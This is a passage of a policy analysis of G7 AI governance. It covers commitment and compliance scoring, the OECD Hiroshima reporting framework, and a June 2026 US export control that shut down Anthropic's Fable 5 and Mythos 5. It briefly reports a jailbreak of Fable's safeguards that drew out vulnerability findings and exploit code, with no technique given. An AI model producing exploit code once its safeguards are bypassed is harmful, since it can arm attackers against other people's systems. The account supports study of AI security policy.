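Kirton describes the Kananaskis commitments as "precise" and "politically obligatory", but the 47 on AI include "We will power AI now and into the future" and a recognition of "the need to respect intellectual property rights". The count includes some promises twice, such as the blueprint, because the annex repeats the main text. Nancy Scott, the group's legal director, finds 23 AI commitments in 2018 where Kirton finds 24, so even colleagues sometimes divide a text differently. The number of commitments is a fair measure of how much attention the leaders gave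 AI, but it doesn't reliably show how much they promised to do.

Kirton also sorts the promises by subject. Of the 24 made at Charlevoix, 21 dealt with risks, or 88 percent. At Kananaskis the figure was eight of 47, or 17 percent. Kirton regards this as a deliberate shift towards AI's rewards. The texts support this reading, but the percentages exaggerate the shift. At least six of the Charlevoix promises have no obvious link to danger, such as involving women as creators of AI and encouraging small companies to use it, and at least three of these must be among the 21. Yet for 2025 Kirton classifies a promise to bring more girls into technical education under gender, not risk. A stricter reading would put about half of the Charlevoix promises under risk, mainly those on privacy, security, safety and bias.

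The eight from Kananaskis are mild. They cover matters such as privacy in public services, personal data, workers whose jobs change and the side effects of energy use. None deals with the dangers of frontier models.

Two other figures from the group are both correct but use different counts. Kirton puts AI at 36 percent of the summit's commitments, dividing the 47 AI commitments by the 130 in the joint statements. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, put digital commitments at 47 percent; the repeated 47 is a coincidence. Their figure also covers quantum technology and the chair's summary. It adds 21 commitments from the quantum statement and one each on AI and quantum from the chair's summary, for 70 digital commitments out of 148. On that wider base, AI alone accounts for 48 commitments, or 32 percent.

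AI's share of the commitments grew partly because the leaders made fewer on other subjects. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt count 469 commitments at Apulia a year earlier, of which 25, or about 5 percent, were on AI.

### How the group scores compliance

The G7 Research Group relies on volunteers, including students, to search public documents and news reports for what each government did after the summit. They give each member +1 for full compliance with a pledge, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. The group converts these scores into percentages, so a government that partly complies with every pledge gets 50 percent.

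The volunteers assessed 20 of the 148 Kananaskis commitments, choosing more from the subjects on which the leaders had made the most commitments. Six of the 20 were on digital issues. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), published just before the next summit, gives the results.

| Pledge | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work with developing countries to close digital divides | 94% | Full |
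| Sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms | 88% | Partial |
| Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | Full |
| Promote investment in quantum research and business | 100% | Full |
| Promote security measures that withstand quantum computers | 88% | Full |
| Promote training for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% | Partial |

Compliance with the six commitments averages 91 percent, the figure given in Kirton (2026), *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. Kirton gives the United States 84 percent, though its four full and two partial scores average 83. The average for all members was 83 percent in December 2025, so some governments improved their scores in the following months. France and Germany, for example, moved from partial to full compliance on AI for small firms.

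Only three of the six pledges come from the AI statement, and one of those, on digital divides, does not mention AI. The other three are about quantum technology. None of the six is among the eight that Kirton marks as recognising risk, so the 91 percent figure does not show whether governments kept their promises on AI risk.

Kirton has published other averages that look inconsistent with this one. In December 2025, Kirton reported an average of 92 percent for AI, based on four pledges, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. In June 2026, the reported average for the longer record was 74 percent, with the United States at 76. The 74 percent figure matches the average in Scott's chapter of *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, which covers 22 assessed pledges on digital subjects generally.

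### How demanding were the pledges?

Kirton thinks the G7 performed well on AI and that Trump was a willing participant, "fully on board" at both Charlevoix and Kananaskis. Kirton takes the high scores as evidence that governments carry out their leaders' promises. He contrasts this with the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, which the United States did not attend and where only five of the leaders' 195 commitments concerned AI.

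The evidence supports the part about Trump's consent. The AI statement was a joint text, the administration sent senior officials to the follow-up meetings, and ministers delivered the energy plan and the blueprint on time. This was a real change from February, when the administration declined to sign the Paris declaration.

The scores are much weaker evidence that the promises changed what governments did. Many of the pledges are to "promote", "support" or "sustain" something, and the group defines these verbs loosely. In the van Nieuwstadt and Goheen chapter on quantum training, to "promote" a policy can mean continuing an old effort, and "should not have to be a new initiative". The rules are fairly strict in other ways. For full marks a government had to take at least three "strong" actions, and a conference that led to nothing new counted as "weak". But the first action listed for Canada,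 which got full marks, is a grant of about 656,000 Canadian dollars to make workplaces more inclusive for women with episodic disabilities, and it has no evident connection with quantum technology.

Nor do the volunteers have to show that a government acted because of the summit. The difficulty is plain in ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, which sets out how members said they were helping firms to adopt AI. Canada's ministry describes the entries as "existing and planned" investments, and several of the largest predate Kananaskis:

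- The EU listed its €200 billion InvestAI initiative, which von der Leyen had announced at the Paris summit.
- Britain listed its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025.
- Germany listed more than €3.5 billion spent under its national strategy since 2018.
- The United States listed its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January 2025, along with a national programme of AI for science and several executive orders.

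The American entry does not mention small firms, which may partly explain why the United States got only a partial score for that pledge. The promised exchange of talent had barely begun by the end of 2025. Mitacs, a Canadian body that places researchers in companies, planned to issue a call for proposals in 2026, partly to "gauge the level of interest".

In fairness to Kirton, the group also did not score the blueprint, the G7 AI Network or the energy work plan. The G7 would have done well on these, since they were specific promises that governments had at least partly kept. A summit can also be useful when it leads governments to continue programmes they might otherwise have cut, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

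The rest of the scorecard suggests that the wording of a pledge made a large difference to its score. Besides the one on quantum investment, three pledges scored 100 percent: to take actions that support biological diversity, to "enhance" border management, and to "continue to work" with developing countries on infrastructure. The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for the critical minerals market, including criteria for a minimum standard. No member complied fully, and France, Germany and Japan got the lowest mark. Ministers also had to produce the AI blueprint and the energy plan, but neither document required the seven governments to agree on a minimum standard.

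The United States did worse where a pledge conflicted with its policy. It scored −1 on the pledges about pressure on Russia, peace in the Middle East and help for countries in debt, and it averaged 73 percent across all 20 pledges. Its better result on technology fits Kirton's view that Trump supported this part of the agenda, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the AI pledges covered things Washington already wanted to do.

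## The Hiroshima reporting framework under the second Trump administration

The reporting framework that the Kananaskis leaders promised to publicise is a questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The OECD opened it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and it has kept running while leaders dropped AI risk from their own texts. Participation is voluntary, so the framework is a fairly good test of how much governments can get from developers just by asking.

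### The questionnaire

In March 2024, Italy's G7 presidency asked the OECD to prepare the reporting framework, and 20 organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. The original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

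| Section | Questions | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying risks | 8 | How it defines risks, tests a system before release, and uses incident reports and outside experts |
| 2. Managing risks and security | 8 | What it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects personal data, copyright and model weights |
| 3. Transparency | 5 | What it publishes about a system's abilities, limits, test results and training data |
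| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | How it builds risk into management, trains staff, records incidents and tells others about them |
| 5. Marking AI content | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| 6. Safety research | 4 | What it spends or works on to make AI safer and limit social harm |
| 7. Wider benefits | 4 | What it does for education, the environment and the UN's development goals |

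Some of these questions are probing, such as one in the second section that covers how the organisation limits access to unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. But the questionnaire is about practices, so a company has to say whether it publishes its safety test results but not what they were. The questions also leave out some of the worst dangers listed in the code, such as chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and each company decides which risks to discuss.

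### One company's answers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its first report in April 2025. The third question is how an organisation tests a model to decide whether it is fit to leave the development stage, which is probably what a government would most want to know. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it with a single sentence referring the reader to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website.

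More than 30 of Anthropic's 39 answers contain no information of their own. In the few that do, Anthropic wrote that it uses incident reports to help identify risks, that new staff learn about its policy for scaling up models safely, and that it had signed an agreement with other developers to share information about threats.

The short answers do not mean that Anthropic was hiding anything. Its website has substantial material, including a long technical document on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model. Anthropic also got the highest grade for information sharing, a B+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts graded nine leading developers. But readers can't compare companies from a page of links, and the company can rewrite the linked pages at any time. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* said the first reports offered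 "unprecedented transparency", which is an overstatement if most of the information in Anthropic's report was already on its website.

### Checks and penalties

Under the OECD's rules, its staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD then publishes each report in full and lists the organisation under the Hiroshima "brand" that G7 leaders asked for in 2024. The rules state that a listing neither endorses the organisation nor certifies that it complies with the code.

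The only penalty is removal from the brand's web page, which the OECD can impose on an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for a further report, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its answers. OECD staff do not check the answers, so someone else would usually have to notice false information or inconsistent conduct.

Nothing happens to a developer that never answers. It has no listing to lose, and its name simply does not appear on the register.

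### What researchers found in the first reports

By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all of them for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They also surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. The study is fairly critical, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

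The study by Bogen and colleagues found that the reports were hard to compare because the organisations had in effect answered different questions. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Some organisations wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest and Anthropic's was 10 pages, according to a table published with the study.

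The answers were also difficult to verify. Most organisations did not separate current practices from plans. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores that would show whether the tests worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which take the form "Does your organization do X?" and invite a general yes. They also noticed that some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, gave less and referred readers to their own documents.

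Other studies are less critical. The OECD (2025) concluded from the first 20 reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, though it relied on the companies' own descriptions. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, uses the OECD's analysis as evidence that the answers varied widely and that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If EU law did influence them, the reports may partly reflect the effect of binding rules that the companies were going to follow anyway.

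Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and suggested ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues recount that participants objected. Their objection is understandable, since a low score would punish a company that had volunteered, while competitors that had not submitted reports would receive no score. But a public ranking is one of the few kinds of pressure a voluntary scheme could apply.

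### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7 digital ministers met in Paris. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. As the OECD (2026) explains, the main changes are:

- Organisations now say whether they develop models, build applications on them or deploy them, and concentrate on the questions for that role.
- The form is simpler and more structured, mainly to help small firms.
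- The questions take account of AI agents.
- Organisations can refer to testing tools in an OECD catalogue and add their own.

The first two changes respond to complaints about the original and should make it easier to compare model developers. The OECD's list of changes does not include outside audits, a minimum set of test results or a penalty for not taking part. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept the same rules as before, including the one that staff would not verify the substance of a report. The OECD repeats on the current register that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

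At the Paris meeting, Japan's representative, Horiuchi Noriko, called for using the revision to bring in more small and medium-sized firms, according to the *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Broader membership is a reasonable aim for a scheme to build trust in AI products, but adding smaller firms does less to bring in the frontier developers for whom the code was written.

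### Who reports and who does not

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 had reported under version 2.0 when the OECD published the new reports on 2 October 2026. Each group included seven Japanese companies (Akinai, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Hitachi and the health technology firm Ubie replaced SoftBank and Preferred Networks in the second group.

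| Based in | April 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | 7 |
| United States | 6 | 6 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **31** |

Most of the growth came from France in the year it held the presidency. Its nine organisations include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. Neither is a frontier developer, though both may have useful things to say about using AI. No organisation in Britain or Italy has reported under either version, although Italy's presidency commissioned the framework. Google, which owns the London laboratory DeepMind, reports from the United States. Four more organisations, none of them a well-known developer, had joined by the end of November, bringing the total under version 2.0 to 35.

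Of the leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported under both versions. Meta and xAI have never reported. Amazon filed a report in October 2025 but had not filed one under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026, despite pledging to. France's Mistral AI, the best-known European developer, made the same pledge but has never reported.

No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, appears on the register, and none is eligible to take part. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's principles on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. The G7's only reporting scheme for AI developers therefore excludes the main rivals of the American companies.

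Pledges to use the framework did not reliably lead to reports. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it and asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. By the end of November, fewer than half of them were on the register. Nine of the 25 organisations that had used the original version had not reported again, and their latest reports were all more than a year old.

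The Hiroshima framework seems to attract developers that already publish a good deal about safety, and so have the least to fear from reporting, but to have no influence over the rest. The Future of Life Institute gave its three highest grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all covered by Hiroshima reports. The other six companies it graded (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are all missing from the register. The comparison is slightly circular because reporting to the OECD counts towards the grade, but only as one of 37 indicators.

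### The Friends Group and the 2026 action plan

Japan has also tried to spread the Hiroshima process to other governments. In May 2024 it started the Friends Group, a voluntary club of countries that support "the spirit" of the process. The group grew from 66 members in March 2026 to 70 by August (69 countries and the EU). Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 52 in October 2026.

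The Friends Group mainly meets, exchanges advice and promotes the framework. Governments can join without regulating anything or making their companies report. Thirty-four members attended the group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, and Japan was the only G7 member among them. Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches, but Bogen and colleagues listed both countries among 13 Friends Group members whose organisations were not eligible to report.

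The meeting produced an action plan for the year, in which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) promised workshops on the reporting framework, seminars on AI governance, an academy with the World Bank to train people from member countries, and a study of how the Hiroshima code fits with national rules. The study's leaders are Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media regulator and Fayston Preparatory School, a South Korean school that has reported under both versions of the framework.

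Much of the plan describes what its members were already doing. Anthropic lists maintaining its Transparency Hub, and the software company Autodesk lists documentation it has published. A few items are more substantial. Singapore offered sessions on chatbot safety and on managing the risks of AI agents, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. The plan is voluntary and sets no target for how many developers should report.

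### A common base for governments?

The G7 digital ministers, including the American representative, commended the revised framework in their declaration of 29 May 2026. They called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform to advance coherence" between different ways of assessing, reporting and reducing AI risk. This was warm language for a G7 text, and it came three months after Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. The framework gave Washington and Brussels something on AI risk that they could both still sign. G7 leaders showed less interest. Their texts at Evian in June did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The digital ministers returned to it in October as existing work they could build on.

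There is a serious case for a common reporting base because a company that works in several countries can describe its practices once, governments can use the same terms in their own rules, and small firms can copy what larger ones do. Bogen and colleagues also found that filling in the form helped company staff clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares the framework to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose work gradually became a common reference point.

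The comparison with the internet leaves out that companies that ignored its standards risked making products that could not communicate with anyone else's. Meta and xAI, by contrast, have sold AI around the world without filing a Hiroshima report. Governments could give developers a reason to file by considering the reports when they buy or fund AI, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. This would cost very little and need no treaty, and it would matter much more to a developer that wants government contracts than a logo on the OECD's website.

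CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability. But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. The Trump administration has not been willing to accept anything close to that. Independent checks of some of the answers would be a smaller step. Bogen and colleagues proposed that reports at least say which parts an outsider has audited and what the auditor found.

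Even honest and audited reports would come too late to warn governments about a particular model. Anthropic's April 2025 report, which linked to the document on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was the company's only one on the register for almost 18 months. In that time the company built Mythos, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's second report appeared in October 2026, four months after the American government had ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

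## The June 2026 American order that cut allies off from Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 summit opened at Evian in France, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a government licence. The restriction applied to Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July, but Mythos came back only for approved American organisations.

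### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it argued that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release broadly. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that Mythos caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy".

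Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers would let the federal government examine such a model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" received it, and the government would help choose those partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order did not mention allies, and it stated that nothing in this part authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

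The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court.

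### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. It reports that none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This testing was close to what governments had planned at Bletchley in 2023, since an allied institute had tested an American model before its public release.

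On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. By Friday morning the matter had reached the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent and other officials had several tense calls with Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and tried to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

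The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models that evening, apologised to its customers and called the order a misunderstanding. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### An export control, not an executive order

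The measure of 12 June was an export control, though some commentary confuses it with the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence for a particular product, with immediate effect and without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June measure the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

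Lutnick's letter covered any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed" exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom were presumably working on the flaw.

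Lutnick had technically imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. The difference meant little that evening, because Anthropic had no licence and the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The legal basis was plausible but untested. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law clearly applies to model weights, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights, and the department has traditionally treated such remote use as a service outside the export rules. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the same doubt. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

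### The security reason

The letter gave no specific reason for the restriction. It cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, and officials gave further explanations by telephone or in the press.

The government said that the flaw was serious and that Anthropic would not deal with it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

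*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) was Anthropic's fullest reply, and it followed more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying some software flaws and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

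Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order kept Fable from Canadian hospitals and banks but did not stop anyone from getting the ability in question.

The government also did not explain why the letter covered Mythos. The reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, while Mythos went only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass. Nor did it explain why officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. This encouraged the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, especially after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But Anthropic had spent months warning publicly about the dangers of Mythos, so officials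 could reasonably take a report of broken safeguards more seriously than they would for another product.

The government also did not explain why it singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Most likely, officials wanted the model offline for everybody and used the fastest power they had. Export law gave them no direct way to stop Anthropic from serving Americans, but barring foreigners had the same result.

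On this reading, the exclusion of allies was a side effect, and the administration had not decided that Canada or Britain was untrustworthy. But Lutnick could have exempted allied citizens. Anthropic still could not have told a Canadian user from a Russian one, so the models would probably have gone offline anyway, but with less damage to relations a few days before a summit. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from the deemed export rule.

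Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A review might have given the State Department a chance to ask about allies.

### How the models came back

The department retreated in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The organisations, which Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", were American companies and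 government agencies. Nine days earlier, leaders at Evian had discussed a scheme with almost the same name that would give allies access.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved American organisations. Foreign defenders therefore still had no access to Mythos after the export controls ended. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to its international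 Glasswing partners.

The company also promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release. It made no such promise to allied governments, although it hoped the arrangement might offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination".

### A voluntary system in name

Within two weeks, OpenAI was in a similar position. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, which its head, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration approved a general release in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls turned a voluntary framework into licensing in all but name, because every developer had now seen what could happen to a company that refused a request.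 The centre consistently opposes the administration, but its argument here is hard to dispute. McGuire, who was more sympathetic to the officials involved, also thought the episode showed that the regime was "kind of mandatory".

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Five Democratic senators had written on 3 August to ask Lutnick and other officials what standards and legal powers they would use to restrict a model, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

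*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, lists what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The last question matters greatly to the G7. Britain's institute was able to help test Fable before its release because Anthropic was free to invite it. If the framework forbids such invitations or requires American approval for them, little remains of the testing plans from Bletchley. Even in the best case for the allies, the executive order puts the American government ahead of them.

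### How the allies answered

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was in Ireland on his way to Evian when reporters asked him about Anthropic. He said the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify", and argued in a Dublin speech that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The second phrase is ambiguous, because a country could get unhindered access either by building its own models or by getting Washington to promise not to switch off American ones.

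The European Commission did not object to controls on dangerous models in general, but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." Regnier also called the episode further proof that Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty and "act on its own terms".

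The timing made things worse in Brussels, because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said that the "Anthropic kill switch" had shown that "tech sovereignty was never abstract". He still wanted Europe to work with the United States and Canada, but "from a position of strength". President Macron pressed for wider access to Mythos, so that European governments could use it to protect energy, water and health networks.

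The practical harm to allies was probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it, and customers could return to the older Claude models. Axios reported that losing the two models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but this is hard to reconcile with such a short period of use. Governments were alarmed because the order, sent by letter on a Friday afternoon, showed that Washington could disable American technology they relied on, which Europeans had long worried about. The order also weakened the case for buying American AI that Kratsios had made in New Delhi four months earlier.

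### The sovereignty plans already under way

The AI sovereignty that concerned these governments is a country's ability to use and build AI without another government's permission. The main plans for achieving it predate the order. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Mark Scott, 2026), an article dated the day of the shutdown, describes these plans but does not mention the shutdown.

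The Commission published its European Tech Sovereignty package on 3 June. It proposed support for European-owned chip factories and cloud computing, and committed the EU to using more open-source technology, which anyone can inspect and run. The package's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would expand the data centres and other infrastructure that frontier models need. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "We can not afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind hospitals and energy grids. But these were still proposals, and Bertuzzi reports that European governments were far from agreeing on how much to spend to end their dependence.

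Canada followed on 4 June with a national AI strategy that combined public investment in computing infrastructure with a search for allies. Canada planned to help "middle powers", countries with some influence but without the resources of the United States or China, develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Carney's government had already set up a Sovereign Tech Alliance with Germany earlier in the year, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere announced that it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. Scott presents the purchase as a result of the alliance. Cohere's head, Aidan Gomez, went to Evian hoping to extend the company's partnerships to every G7 country, with customers owning their models, data and computers.

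The EU was also seeking partners outside the G7. It announced closer work on AI with South Korea on 10 June and signed a digital partnership with Brazil the next day.

The movement for AI sovereignty therefore predated the American order, but the order made its case easier to put to voters and customers. Sakana, a leading Japanese developer, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to a commentary in Lawfare. In Britain, a group of companies including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites the plans as one sign of a wider push for independence.

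### Towards Washington or away from it

The case for a shared arrangement with Washington is that the allies were far behind the United States in AI. A government that wants to find the flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker does needs a very strong model right away, and in June 2026 the strongest were American. Europe could not quickly end its dependence on American technology. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that even Europe's planned computing centres would mostly run on chips from Nvidia, an American company. For a government in this position, the sensible response to a sudden cut-off is to negotiate terms that make another one less likely.

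Washington had reasons to agree. Its own AI Action Plan called for allies to build on American technology, and customers who fear a shutdown will look elsewhere. McGuire added that other countries would soon build models as capable as Mythos, and that the United States had no international strategy to prevent their use against it. Washington would struggle to carry out such a strategy without the allies it had just cut off.

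The same facts also support the case for independence. Under any arrangement, Washington could still cut off access, and the administration had already done so without publishing criteria or naming a specific threat. A government that accepted American terms might also become more dependent on the models, and so lose more if access were cut again. Open-weight models offer a partial alternative, because nobody can remotely disable a copy that a ministry runs on its own computers. But they were some months behind the best closed models, and many of the most popular were Chinese. RUSI warns that restrictions on American models could therefore help China win users, particularly in poorer countries.

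Governments could press for access to American models now while investing in alternatives for later, which is how Al Majalla describes Europe's approach. A credible alternative would also give Europe more leverage in negotiations. But the two efforts compete for money and political attention, and a reliable American offer would weaken the case for spending billions on a domestic model that might be worse.

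Much therefore depended on whether Washington would limit its own freedom to act, such as by promising notice or exempting allied countries in advance. American reformers focused mostly on American companies. The Atlantic Council proposed public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period, a right of appeal and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. Under its plan, the executive branch would have to send its evidence to congressional committees within 48 hours, but would not have to tell allied governments anything.

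## The Evian summit of June 2026

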